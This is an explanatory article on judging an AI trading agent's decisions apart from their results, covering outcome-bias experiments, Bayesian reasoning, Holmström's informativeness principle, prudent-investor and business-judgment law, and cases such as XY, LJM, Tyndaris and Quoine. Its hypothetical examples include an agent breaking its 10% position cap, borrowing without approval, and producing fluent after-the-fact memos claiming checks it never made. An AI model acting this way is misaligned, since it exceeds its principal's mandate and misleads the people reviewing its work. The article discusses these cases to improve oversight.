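# Judging an AI agent's financial decisions when the result is poor

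## Judging a decision apart from its result

In finance, an AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as placing orders or signing contracts, without a person approving each one. The term does not imply that the software is an agent in law, with the duties of a broker or trustee. The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for, who normally keeps the gains and bears the losses. The principal's instructions and limits form the mandate, which sets the agent's goals, the assets it may trade, the size of its positions, the risk it may take and the actions that need approval first.

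A loss alone rarely shows whether an AI agent did something wrong, because prices move for reasons that nobody could have known when the agent placed the order. Law and regulation use both process-based and outcome-based standards. A process-based standard tests how the agent made the decision, given what it knew or could reasonably have known at the time. An outcome-based standard tests what the decision produced, such as a return, a price obtained or a harm to a customer.

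### Four combinations of decision and result

Suppose a retired teacher gives an agent $50,000 to invest. The agent may buy shares and index funds, but it may put at most 10% of the account into any one company and must ask her before borrowing. There are four cases, because a decision can be proper or improper and can make or lose money.

| | The account gains | The account loses |
|---|---|---|
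| Proper decision | The agent checks current prices, buys a broad index fund within its limits, and the fund rises 6%. | The agent reads a drug maker's filings and puts 4% of the account into its shares. A clinical trial fails unexpectedly and the shares halve. |
| Improper decision | The agent puts 40% of the account into one chip maker, and the shares double. | The agent borrows without asking, buys more of a falling share, and the share keeps falling. |

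The drug-maker and chip-maker trades are the hard cases. The first lost the teacher $1,000 and the second earned her $20,000. If she judges by the balance, she will switch off the agent that behaved properly and keep the one that ignored her limit. If that agent again puts 40% of $50,000 into one company and the shares halve, she will lose $10,000. She is also unlikely to look into the chip-maker trade, since people seldom investigate a gain.

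### Five review questions

Staying inside the mandate is only part of a proper decision. An agent can respect every limit and still buy on last week's price. A reviewer can break the matter into five questions:

1. Was the decision authorised? The mandate must allow the action at that size, or the principal must have approved it. The 40% position fails here.
2. Was it informed? The agent needed the facts that a careful decision called for and that it could have obtained at the time. Trading on a stale price is a failure of this kind.
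3. Was it reasoned? The facts must support the action, given the principal's goals. The agent's rationale (the reasons it states) is the obvious place to look, though the stated reasons may differ from whatever produced the action.
4. Was it executed as decided? An agent that settles on selling 100 shares and sends an order for 1,000 has gone wrong after the thinking was over.
5. Was it monitored afterwards? Somebody or something had to watch the position and respond when conditions changed.

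A failure on one question can be enough to make the decision improper, even if that failure did not cause the loss. For example, an agent may buy using an outdated price and then lose money because a factory burned down, a loss that a current price would not have prevented.

Reviewers can also fairly consider later events when they judge the agent's monitoring. A 10% fall on the day after a purchase doesn't affect whether the purchase was sound, but it is relevant to the next decision, whether to keep holding, because the agent could see the fall by then.

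### Outcome bias

People find it hard to ignore the result when judging a decision, even when they mean to. Psychologists call it outcome bias when people rate the same decision as worse because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested for this bias in five experiments. A bad result can be a fair clue to what the decision maker knew, so they first gave their subjects everything relevant that the decision maker had known, including the probabilities, and then added the result. Any remaining effect of the result on the ratings was bias.

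In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. Subjects rated that decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, decisions that succeeded scored 0.70 points higher than those that failed. The experimenters asked the last eight subjects whether the result should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the result, but all four had rated the successes higher.

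The third experiment is closer to trading. Subjects rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30, and the instructions described every chance event as the spin of a fair roulette wheel. In one case a man could take a sure $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. If he took the gamble, subjects rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across all such pairs the gap averaged 9.9 points. Subjects even marked people down for missed gains. The man who took the sure $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. A principal who learns that an agent sold a share just before its price jumped is in much the same position as these subjects.

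Subjects may have taken "quality of the decision" to include the result, or suspected that the physician knew more than the text disclosed. Baron and Hershey addressed both possibilities in their fourth experiment, with 29 subjects. They stated that the physician had no further information and did not perform the operation, and they excluded ratings from anyone who thought the result should count. A smaller bias remained, of 2.9 points on the 60-point scale. The result also biased forecasts of the physician's future competence, and a similar bias could affect decisions about whether to keep using an agent.

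In the last experiment, with 111 students, the result outweighed good evidence about the quality of the decision. Each subject read about a fellow student who picked decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a mystery deck of unknown mix. In one version, the student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is a mistake after a red card, which is some evidence that the mystery deck has more red cards than black, but it is correct after a black card. The student who lost both draws had therefore decided better than the student who won both. Of the 29 subjects who read that both draws won, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

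Most of these samples were small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) recruited 707 people online for a replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and kept 692 after exclusions. They registered their analysis in advance and used only the bypass case, and each participant saw one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the choice himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. These effects are larger than those found in 1988, but the designs differ, so the comparison is rough.

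Unlike participants in the original study, most participants in the replication thought that the result *should* count, with averages above 4 on a five-point scale, so they were not breaking their own rule by rating successes higher. The 44 people who said it should not count also rated successes higher (1.71 against 0.96), but that is a small sample. The study also had no group that rated the decision without hearing a result, so it cannot show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

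Baron and Hershey warn that knowing about the bias does not remove it. Changing what the reviewer sees, and when, looks more promising. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and colleagues (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision maker's intentions before asking for an evaluation. A firm reviewing an agent's trade could go further and hide every price dated after the order until the reviewer has graded the decision.

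### When a loss is evidence

None of this makes results irrelevant. Baron and Hershey are explicit that a result is fair evidence when the judge lacks information that the decision maker had, and more so when the decision maker has a motive to mislead about it. If the result is all that anyone knows, then suspecting a bad decision behind a bad result is a reasonable starting point. Results can also teach something over a run of similar decisions, as repeated draws reveal the mix of a deck. (How long a run of trading returns has to be is a statistical problem of its own.)

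An example with invented numbers shows how much a single loss is worth. Suppose that 20% of an agent's decisions are improper, that 60% of improper decisions lose money, and that 30% of proper ones do. Out of 1,000 decisions, 200 are improper and 120 of those lose. The other 800 are proper and 240 of those lose. That makes 360 losses, of which 120 followed an improper decision. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

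P(improper | loss) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33%

The loss raises the probability that the decision was improper from 20% to 33%. That is a good reason to open a review, but it doesn't settle whether the decision was improper, since two-thirds of losses followed proper decisions. Of the 640 decisions that made money, 80 were improper, so a principal who reviews only the losses misses 40% of the improper decisions.

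In this example, the reviewer also has a log of what the agent did. The log has a flag on 90% of improper decisions and 10% of proper ones, and its errors don't depend on whether the trade lost money. The table gives the probability that the decision was improper.

| What the log shows | Log alone | Log and a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 69% | 82% |
| No flag | 2.7% | 5.3% |

With no log, the loss moves the estimate by 13 percentage points. If the log is clean, the same loss moves it by less than 3. If the log flags the decision, the loss still moves the estimate by 13 points, because a flag from this log leaves real doubt.

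With a perfect record the loss has no effect at all. Write *c* for the agent's complete conduct: the limits it faced, the information it had or could have obtained, its actual reasoning, the orders it sent and what it did afterwards. Under a process-based standard, whether the decision was proper depends on *c* and on nothing else. Once the reviewer knows *c*, the probability of impropriety is either 0 or 1, and so

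P(improper | *c*, loss) = P(improper | *c*)

A reviewer who knows all of that and still marks the agent down for the loss makes the same mistake as Baron and Hershey's subjects. In practice, no reviewer knows all of *c*. The agent's actual reasoning is the hardest part to recover, so a loss usually still provides some evidence about the decision.

Some losses are much stronger evidence than the one in the example. If the mandate caps a share purchase at $1,000 and forbids borrowing, a purchase that follows these rules cannot lose $5,000. Even without the log, a loss of that size on one purchase proves that something went wrong, but it does not show which of the five questions the agent failed.

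### Holmström's informativeness principle

Economists reached a closely related result by asking how to pay people. In a "moral hazard" problem, a principal hires a worker and cannot see the worker's effort, only a payoff that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Basing pay on the payoff gives the worker a reason to try, but it also exposes the worker to risk, for which workers want compensation. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows when a contract should use information besides the payoff.

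The contract should use any signal that adds to what the payoff reveals about the worker's actions. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains that such signals reduce uncertainty about the worker's conduct, which means a smaller premium for bearing risk. The article adds that many firms ignore this principle, since they often do not adjust chief executives' bonuses for rival firms' performance.

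For the formal version, let *a* be the action, *x* the payoff and *y* the other signal, and let *f*(*x*, *y* | *a*) be the probability density of seeing *x* and *y* together after action *a*. As Duke University's *Information in moral hazard* (2025) states the theorem, *y* is worthless to the contract exactly when *x* is "sufficient", which means that *x* alone already carries everything the pair can reveal about *a*. The density then splits into two factors:

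*f*(*x*, *y* | *a*) = *g*(*x* | *a*) · *h*(*x*, *y*)

The action appears only in *g*, which does not contain *y*. Once *x* is known, the distribution of *y* is the same whatever the worker did, so *y* adds no information about which action the worker took. If the density does not split in this way, the contract should also depend on *y*.

A signal can pass this test even if the agent has no influence over it. Suppose an agent that buys broad baskets of shares returns −5% in a month when the market returns −6%. The agent did not affect the market's return, but that return still helps in judging the agent's choices, because the market's decline probably caused much of the loss.

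The Bayesian example applies the principle with the record of conduct *c* in place of the payoff and the result *x* as the extra signal whose value is in doubt. If *c* reveals the action completely, the density splits and *x* adds nothing, but *x* may still help when *c* leaves part of the action hidden, as it did with the imperfect log.

Only the theorem's claim about information carries over to reviewing an AI agent's decisions. Holmström's contract sets pay in advance to motivate someone, whereas a review assigns fault afterwards, and trading software does not work for a bonus. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* says economists believe the theorem is the most robust result in this literature, but the original proof assumes the first-order approach, which replaces the worker's full choice of effort with the condition that a small change in effort would bring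 no benefit.

### Process accountability and the paperwork objection

Much of the laboratory evidence on people supports holding decision makers accountable for their process rather than their results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge the attitudes of others, and compared subjects who had to answer for how they reached their judgements with subjects who had to answer for accuracy. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, credit them with showing that process accountability gives better-calibrated probability judgements, meaning that events to which people assign 70% happen closer to 70% of the time. The proposed explanation is that a demand for accuracy adds pressure without guidance, which Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared to shouting "get a hit" at a batter. But they also found that people who had to justify their process more often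 took irrelevant information into account, as Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) mention in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*.

Later studies weaken the case for process accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that it helped in simple tasks, where people could weigh each cue separately, but not in complex tasks, where the cues interact. Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit in either kind of task. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how toxic pictured bugs were from four visible features, and one group had to explain its reasoning on 20 of the 250 practice trials. Having to explain lowered people's confidence on those trials but changed neither their accuracy nor their strategy.

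The strongest evidence for judging by outcomes comes from a ten-month forecasting tournament reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). The study randomly assigned 1,850 people to answer for their process, their accuracy or both, over as many as 137 questions about world events. Error was measured by the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The pooled forecasts scored 0.277 when people answered for accuracy, 0.297 when they answered for both and 0.330 when they answered for process. Answering for process did make forecasters' written explanations more useful to other people. However, the tournament differs greatly from a review of one losing trade, because much of the luck averages out over that many questions with clear answers but not in a single trade.

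Chang and colleagues' scoring method also shows how a process standard can end up rewarding paperwork. Half of each process score came from trained raters who read the forecasters' reasoning. The other half measured activity by counting forecasts per question, links in the written justifications, clicks on news stories and longer comments. The forecasters did not know the exact formula, so deliberate gaming probably does not explain their lower accuracy. If they had known it, they could have raised their scores more easily by adding links than by thinking harder.

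The main objection to process review is that people can follow the accepted procedure and then cite it to excuse a poor result. Patil and colleagues describe how process accountability can "degenerate into bureaucratic rituals" in this way. The objection is more serious for AI agents because a language model can write a fluent investment memo for almost any trade in seconds, even after making the trade.

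A process standard has to test how carefully the agent actually made the decision. Under the informativeness principle, a document has no value as evidence if the agent would produce it in the same form after a careful decision and a careless one, however long it is. Suppose two agents file identical memos saying they have read a company's latest accounts, and only their logs differ. One log shows that the agent fetched the accounts nine minutes before the order, and that the revenue figure in its memo matches them. The other log shows no such request. Reviewers can approach the other review questions the same way. On authorisation, for instance, they compare the size of the order with the cap and ignore the line in the memo that reads "within limits".

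Even a standard of this kind can enshrine a bad method, but results over many decisions can be used to test it. Chang and colleagues chose which activities to count based on which had been associated with accuracy in the tournament's three earlier years. A principal can likewise check, across hundreds of an agent's trades, whether the steps they reward in review are associated with better results, and stop rewarding those that aren't.

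## How courts judge human managers who lose money

Courts have long had to separate bad decisions from bad luck when people manage money for others. In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory* (1830), Judge Putnam of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts refused to make trustees, who manage property for the benefit of others, pay for a fall in share prices. The trustees had invested a $50,000 fund in shares of manufacturing and insurance companies. The income went to a widow, and the capital was to pass later to the college and the hospital. When the shares fell, the college and the hospital asked the trustees to make up the difference.

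Their lawyers argued that such shares were unsafe because the capital could be lost. Putnam answered that the same was true of bank shares, mortgages and government debt: "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard." A trustee had to act faithfully and use sound discretion, investing the way prudent people invest their own money for the long term. These trustees had good reason for their choice, since the widow's husband, a careful investor, had recently put nearly half his property into manufacturing shares. Putnam added that the trustees could not have bought lottery tickets with the fund, even if the husband had played lotteries regularly and always won.

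The trustees had other defences too. The will gave them wide discretion, so Putnam would have held them liable only for gross neglect or wilful mismanagement. A probate court had also approved their choice of shares years earlier, and nobody had appealed. Later courts and legislatures took up Putnam's description of the prudent investor rather than these defences.

### The prudent investor rule

The modern version is the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law for US states that a national conference of commissioners approved in 1994. Nearly all 50 states had enacted it by the end of 2023, according to Financial History (2024). The Maine Legislature's bill to adopt it, *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995), includes the commissioners' official comments.

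Under the Act, a trustee must invest as a prudent investor would, with reasonable care, skill and caution, in light of the trust's purposes and circumstances. The trustee must make a reasonable effort to verify the relevant facts, spread the investments unless there is a special reason not to, keep costs reasonable and continue to monitor the trust's holdings. Courts apply an objective standard, comparing professional trustees with prudent professionals and amateurs with prudent amateurs.

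The comments cite *Estate of Collins*, a 1977 California case, as an example of trustees failing in their duty. The trustees made a loan secured by a junior mortgage on undeveloped land, which meant an earlier lender would be repaid first. They did not have the land appraised, and they accepted an unaudited financial statement. The court held them liable for the losses. Both failures could be seen on the day of the loan, regardless of what happened to the land later.

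The Act explicitly bars hindsight. Courts must judge compliance by the facts and circumstances at the time of the trustee's decision or action because, as the official comment on this clause puts it, "Trustees are not insurers." The Massachusetts Legislature's *Determination of compliance with prudent investor rule* keeps the time-of-decision test but omits the words "not by hindsight", which probably changes little. The New Hampshire General Court's *Reviewing Compliance* goes further than the model Act. It requires courts to look at the trustee's conduct rather than the return, and it provides that trailing a financial index is not evidence of a breach, although a statistician would give such a shortfall at least a little weight.

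The Act also requires courts to judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio. Suppose a trust owns $1 million of shares and spends $10,000 on options that pay out if the market falls by more than 20%. The market rises and the options expire worthless. Judged alone, the purchase was a total loss, but it insured the portfolio against a large fall, and a prudent trustee might make it again.

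This rule can also count against a trustee. During the 1973 oil embargo, shares in international oil companies fell while shares in domestic oil producers and coal companies rose. An investor who held only international oil companies might have had a sound reason for buying each one, but had taken a risk that a few other purchases would have reduced. The commissioners call this risk "uncompensated" because investors earn no extra return for owning too few kinds of share.

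### The business judgment rule

Company directors receive more protection than trustees. Mondaq's *The Disney Decision* describes the business judgment rule as a presumption that disinterested, independent directors informed themselves and acted in good faith. Under the rule, courts leave a decision alone if any rational business purpose explains it.

In *Brehm v. Eisner*, as quoted by the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, the Delaware Supreme Court said directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they have a personal interest in the decision or lack independence, act in bad faith, make a decision with no rational business purpose, or follow a grossly negligent process. The list does not include a large loss. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996) found that the rule protected directors because they appeared to have followed procedures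 to inform themselves before approving contracts with health care providers. He wrote that directors are not liable just because a judge later thinks their decision was stupid, or even egregious, if their process was rational or they followed it in good faith.

However, a court can respect directors' judgement only if they considered the matter. Disney shareholders who sued over the hiring and dismissal of an executive, Michael Ovitz, alleged that the board had abandoned all responsibility for considering the matter. A Delaware court treated those allegations, which were still unproven, as putting the board's good faith directly in question.

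The difference between the two rules could matter when people choose AI agents to manage money. A trustee who spends ten minutes choosing an agent for a family trust may be liable for an ordinary lack of care. A board that chooses one just as hastily to invest the company's spare cash may keep its protection unless a court finds the haste grossly negligent.

### The XY judgment

An English case shows in detail how a court examines a large loss. Former Ferrari chairman Luca Cordero di Montezemolo, his son Matteo and a family investment company, the claimants, put around €100 million into a Luxembourg fund, according to *G I Globinvestment Ltd and ors v XY ERS UK Ltd*, a summary by XXIV, a barristers' chambers that represented several of the defendants. Father and son also bought similar products outside the fund. A market crash could push these products to a set barrier, after which an investor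 might lose everything, and markets crashed in March 2020.

The family sued their adviser XY ERS UK and nine other defendants for fraud and related wrongs. They also brought claims against XY that did not depend on dishonesty, including negligence and breach of rules set by the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). After a seven-week trial, Jacobs (2025) rejected every claim in *GI Globinvestment Ltd & Ors v XY ERS UK Limited & Ors*.

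XY argued that it was not really an adviser because it offered ideas, the contract left every decision to the clients, and from mid-2017 its slides carried a disclaimer. Jacobs disagreed, because the contract referred to recommendations and because clients also make the final decision when solicitors and accountants advise them. XY therefore had to use reasonable care and skill to recommend suitable investments and to warn of their risks. Because these were professional clients, XY could assume they were able to understand the risks, but it still had to tell them what the risks were.

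To decide whether XY had been negligent, Jacobs asked whether any reasonably competent adviser could have given the same advice. The test comes from *Rubinstein v HSBC* (2011), where the judge pointed out that it differs from asking whether the adviser took care. An adviser who chose a suitable fund by a poor method would pass, because the test doesn't examine every step of the process. It assesses the advice as it stood when XY gave it, rather than its outcome.

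The evidence was mostly about what each side knew and thought before the crash. The family said they had asked for safe capital, ready access to their money and returns of around 3% a year. Jacobs reviewed the meetings, XY's presentations, the products' term sheets, the fund's offering documents and a 2018 letter in which XY advised that its strategy fitted the objectives. Marco Nuzzo, who looked after the family's investments, had known there was a real risk of losing capital and had still thought the fund fitted the family company's objectives. Jacobs concluded that XY could reasonably think so too, and that the losses were caused by a known risk rather than a failing by XY.

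XY's contract made its services subject to any "limit or restrictions" that the client specified, and the family argued that their investment objectives were such limits. Jacobs held that an objective is a goal to be achieved, whereas a limit is something the other party must not do. "Preserve my capital" is a goal, which an agent can fail to reach without disobeying anyone, while "Never hold more than 10% in one company" is a limit. A principal who writes only goals into an AI agent's mandate will find it hard to show that a losing trade was unauthorised.

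The family also pointed to a witness's statement that XY never checked whether the fund suited Matteo. The FCA's rules required an adviser to assess whether an investment suited the client, but Jacobs treated the issue as whether the investments were in fact suitable. He added that a claim based on the missing assessment would have failed anyway, because an assessment would not have changed what XY proposed or what the clients chose.

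The negligence claim would have failed even if the clients had proved ordinary negligence, because the contract limited XY's liability to fraud, wilful misconduct and gross negligence. Gross negligence means mistakes serious enough to be shocking or startling. Jacobs upheld the clause because the clients were experienced and had at least as much bargaining power as XY. The clause could not have blocked a claim for negligent service if the clients had been "consumers", but he found that father and son were not, given the scale and variety of their trading and their use of borrowed money. A small saver would have a better chance of escaping such a clause, whether they hired an adviser or a firm that ran an AI agent. The clause did not affect claims that private individuals brought under the FCA's rules, but those failed for the reasons already given.

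Jacobs found no fault with the strategy but did not decide whether the last few purchases outside the fund were sensible. These came shortly before the crash, the last on 6 March 2020. The family argued at trial that nothing could justify buying so late, but they had not made that argument in their written claim, which treated the products as a whole. To decide it, Jacobs would have needed evidence of what Nuzzo and Matteo knew about the market's volatility in those days and why they were still willing to buy.

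### The LJM settlement

LJM, a US group of investment advisers, ran funds that followed a "net short" options strategy, meaning they sold more options than they bought. Selling options brings in steady payments but exposes the seller to very large losses if the market moves sharply. In February 2018 volatility jumped and the funds lost more than $1 billion.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2025), alleged in *SEC v. Caine*, filed in 2021, that LJM and two managers, Anthony Caine and Anish Parvataneni, misled investors about the worst loss they could expect and about how LJM managed risk. It also alleged that they breached their fiduciary duties, and that the false statements helped them attract more money and earn millions in compensation. It did not charge LJM with losing investors' money. The defendants agreed to final judgments on 30 June 2025 without admitting or denying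 the allegations, so they were never tested at trial.

The size of the payments also reflects what the case was about. The defendants must give up $3.8 million in gains and pay $1.5 million in interest and $0.7 million in penalties, a total of about $6 million, or 0.6% of a $1 billion loss. The judgments also bar Caine for three years, and Parvataneni for one, from managing or advising on investments for anyone outside their immediate families.

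XY's clients and LJM's investors both took on the risk of a rare crash. Jacobs found that XY's clients knew about the risk, while the SEC alleged that LJM had given its investors false estimates of it. Anyone reviewing an AI agent's loss therefore needs to know what the agent and its supplier told the principal about the risk beforehand. An agent that sells options within its limits may have done nothing wrong if it warned that a crash could wipe out the account, but it may be at fault for the same trade if it said without any basis that the worst case was a 5% loss.

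### Breach and causation

A person who sues over a careless decision can normally recover only the loss that the carelessness caused, so the court has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the manager had acted properly.

The retired teacher has $50,000, and the agent may put at most 10% of the account, or $5,000, into any one company. Suppose the agent buys shares that halve in value, and any money it should not have spent on them would have gone into an index fund that fell 4%.

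| What the agent did | Actual loss | Loss with proper conduct | Loss caused by the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought $20,000 of the shares, against a cap of $5,000 | $10,000 | $3,100 | $6,900 |
| Bought $5,000 without reading the accounts, which contained a clear warning | $2,500 | $200 | $2,300 |
| Bought $5,000 without reading the accounts, which contained nothing alarming | $2,500 | $2,500 | $0 |

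If the agent had bought only the permitted $5,000 of shares instead of making the oversized purchase, the teacher would still have lost $2,500 on them, plus $600 on the $15,000 that belonged in the index fund. She cannot recover that $3,100 from the agent's operator. If the shares had doubled, she would have had no loss to claim, although the agent would still have broken its limit.

When the accounts contained nothing alarming, a careful agent would have bought the same shares, so the breach caused no loss. Jacobs applied the same reasoning in remarks on XY's missing suitability check. But the agent was equally careless whether or not the accounts contained a warning, because it didn't read them either way. A principal deciding whether to keep the agent should therefore treat the two purchases alike, even though a court awarding damages has to treat them differently.

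Regulators can also act on a breach that caused no loss. Jacobs noted that a firm that breaks the FCA's rules may be disciplined or lose its authorisation, even where the client has no right to sue over the breach.

### Delegating to an AI agent

Trust law once barred trustees from letting anyone else choose investments. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act reversed this. A trustee may delegate by using reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the agent, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing the agent's actions. A trustee who does this is not liable for the agent's decisions. The agent owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with the terms, and submits to the jurisdiction of the state's courts.

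Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, argues that the agent could probably be an AI system. The Act does not define "agent", he found no state or federal statute that rules out AI systems, and courts applying the delegation rules have examined the trustee's conduct rather than the agent's credentials. Before choosing a system, a trustee would have to study its data, methods, risk controls and past performance. The trustee would also have to set limits on which assets it may trade and how much risk it may take, keep major decisions, and then check the system's results, its compliance with the limits and any changes to the model. Palkowski concedes that an opaque system makes it harder for a trustee to prove a prudent choice, and he thinks that relying on one without meaningful review would break the rule.

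Palkowski's two main cases, *In re Estate of Cooper* (2005) and *O'Neill v. O'Neill* (2006), long predate AI agents, so he is arguing for how courts should extend the Act. He also leaves unsettled whether a careful trustee is liable for an AI system's mistakes, because he says the system can be an "agent" under the Act but also calls it a tool for which the trustee remains responsible. Suppose a trustee chooses a well-tested system, sets sensible limits and reviews it every month, but the system buys shares using a week-old price and loses $50,000. The trustee is not liable if the system is an agent, but if it is a tool, the trustee made the purchase and has to answer for the failure to check the price.

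The official comments that the Maine Legislature printed with its bill explain that the Act frees the trustee from responsibility because it makes the agent responsible to the trust, so that the trustee can enforce the terms for the beneficiaries. Software has no money and cannot answer to a court, so this works only if a company, such as the system's vendor, accepts the agent's duty. Many vendors will want to disclaim that duty, but the comments warn that a trustee could not prudently sign an agreement that left the trust with no recourse against reckless mismanagement. Where no company accepts the duty, courts should treat the system as the trustee's tool rather than as an agent, because otherwise the beneficiaries could suffer from a careless purchase and have nobody to hold responsible.

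### Reviewing the design and the trade

Professional standards raise a similar problem for investment firms. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, requires its members to have a "reasonable and adequate basis" for investment actions. The Institute's blog post *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) argues that when a system trades without human approval, this basis shifts from the reasons for each trade to the reasons for the system's design. (The post is its author's opinion, not necessarily the Institute's.) People no longer decide on each trade, so they should answer for the system's limits, its triggers and the rules on when it must refer a decision to a person.

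The post's best example is a portfolio that slowly becomes too concentrated although no single trade breaks a limit. A reviewer who looked only at individual trades would miss the problem. The prudent investor rule leads to the same criticism because it focuses on the whole portfolio. The post also warns of "governance drift", in which a firm keeps giving a system more freedom because it seems to work, while oversight stays the same. It recommends that investment committees track how often a system operates close to its limits and where people have overridden it.

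How much a system's design reveals about a trade depends on the kind of system. The post opens with a portfolio that rebalances at 3:07 a.m. because volatility has crossed a threshold. When the rules are fixed like this, anyone with the design and the market data can work out what the system would do. An agent built on a language model has more freedom. Its design may tell it to read a company's latest accounts, but the download may fail and the agent may buy anyway. It may also misread a figure or order the wrong number of shares. A firm that reviewed only the design would see a sensible instruction to read the accounts, but wouldn't learn that the agent had bought without reading them.

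A design review would also make damages hard to calculate. To decide how much of a loss a breach caused, a court needs to know which trade went wrong and what a proper trade would have been. Jacobs could not judge the purchases of March 2020 because the parties had argued about the strategy and brought no evidence about particular trades. A court would have the same problem if a firm kept only its design documents.

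If only the approval of an agent were reviewed, the ban on hindsight would also exclude information that was available when the agent acted. Suppose a firm approves an agent's design in January, and in March the agent buys a bank's shares an hour after the bank announces heavy losses. A reviewer judging only the approval has to ignore the announcement as hindsight, but one who also reviews the purchase can consider it, because the agent should have taken it into account before buying.

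## Two lawsuits over decisions made by software

In the XY case, people recommended and chose the investments. In *Tyndaris v VWM*, a London case, and *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case, software placed the disputed trades without a person approving each one. *Tyndaris* was a dispute between an investor and the manager it had hired. *Quoine* concerned a contract between strangers, and the judges had to decide what it means to "know" something when a computer makes the contract.

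### Tyndaris v VWM

In March 2017 Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, had lunch in Dubai with Raffaele Costa, whose firm Tyndaris was about to offer a fund run entirely by AI. Financial Advisor, citing court filings, reports that Costa then shared simulations showing double-digit returns. VWM, a company on Li's side, signed a management agreement later that year. *AI-powered investments* (2019), an article by the law firm Simmons & Simmons based on both sides' pleadings, explains that VWM wanted a fund that traded without human intervention, to remove emotion and bias.

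The trading signals came from K1, a supercomputer developed by the Austrian company 42.cx. Tyndaris said K1 would scan live news and social media to gauge investors' mood, predict the price of US stock futures and send orders to a broker. It would also set its own stop-losses, which are orders to close a position once the loss reaches a chosen level. At its peak the account had $2.5 billion invested, of which $250 million was Li's cash and the rest came from Citigroup.

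Live trading began in December 2017. The account lost about $22 million, including $20 million on 14 February 2018, when a stop-loss order closed a losing position. VWM demanded that Tyndaris suspend trading. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that it had invested because Tyndaris misrepresented what K1 could do.

The size of the loss is poor evidence against K1. The $20 million was 0.8% of the account's peak value, which is an ordinary daily move for the stock market. The loss was large for Li, at 8% of his own cash, because he had borrowed nine dollars for every dollar he put in.

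VWM's misrepresentation claim did not depend on the market. Tyndaris had stated that K1 had undergone extensive live testing and backtesting (running a strategy on past data to see how it would have done). The two sides disputed how thorough the backtesting had been. Test records from before the agreement could largely settle that dispute, and they would be the same if K1 had made money. The SEC's case against LJM was similarly based on what managers told investors beforehand.

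The argument about the stop-loss is harder to separate from the result. Li's lawyers argued that the order would not have been triggered if K1 had been as sophisticated as Costa led him to believe. But a stop-loss only takes effect when a position is losing, and a sensibly chosen one will sometimes sell just before the price recovers. To show a fault, VWM would need evidence that K1 did not choose the level that day in the way Tyndaris had promised. For example, if Tyndaris had promised a level that adapted to market conditions and K1 used a fixed percentage, the promise was false whether or not the order lost money.

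Another issue in the pleadings was whether Tyndaris had used K1 as a prudent professional manager would, and how much human intervention was appropriate. The question of intervention was awkward for VWM, which had asked for none. Still, Simmons & Simmons expect that a manager will usually owe a duty of reasonable care and skill, even when it licenses the system from another company. They also expect managers to argue that an AI system's independent decisions break the chain of causation between the manager and the loss, but doubt that a court would accept this in the short term.

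The High Court was due to hear the case in 2020. No outcome or ruling on the merits is known, so the case is useful for its arguments but is not legal authority on who pays when an AI system loses money.

### How B2C2 sold ether at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It was also the exchange's main market maker, a trader that constantly offers both to buy and to sell so that other customers can always find someone to trade with. B2C2, an English company, was a smaller market maker there. The trial judgment, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), sets out what went wrong:

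1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems. By an oversight, it did not make the matching changes to its Quoter Program, which fetched prices from other exchanges and used them to post Quoine's own orders. The program stopped posting offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Somebody had disabled the alert for such failures, so Quoine did not notice.
2. Over the next six days other customers used up the old orders. By the evening of 19 April the order book, which lists the open offers, was "abnormally thin".
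3. The exchange used the order book to value its customers' borrowing. Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine, and with so few orders left the system calculated that their collateral was too small. It automatically began to buy ether with their bitcoin, at the best price on offer, to repay the loans.
4. Pulsar's purchases began at 0.03949 bitcoin per ether, close to the market price, and rose to 0.04233, where Quoine's old orders ran out. The next offers, from other traders, ranged from 0.05 to 1 bitcoin.
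5. At 11.52 p.m. B2C2's software posted offers at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. Nothing cheaper was left, so the exchange accepted them.

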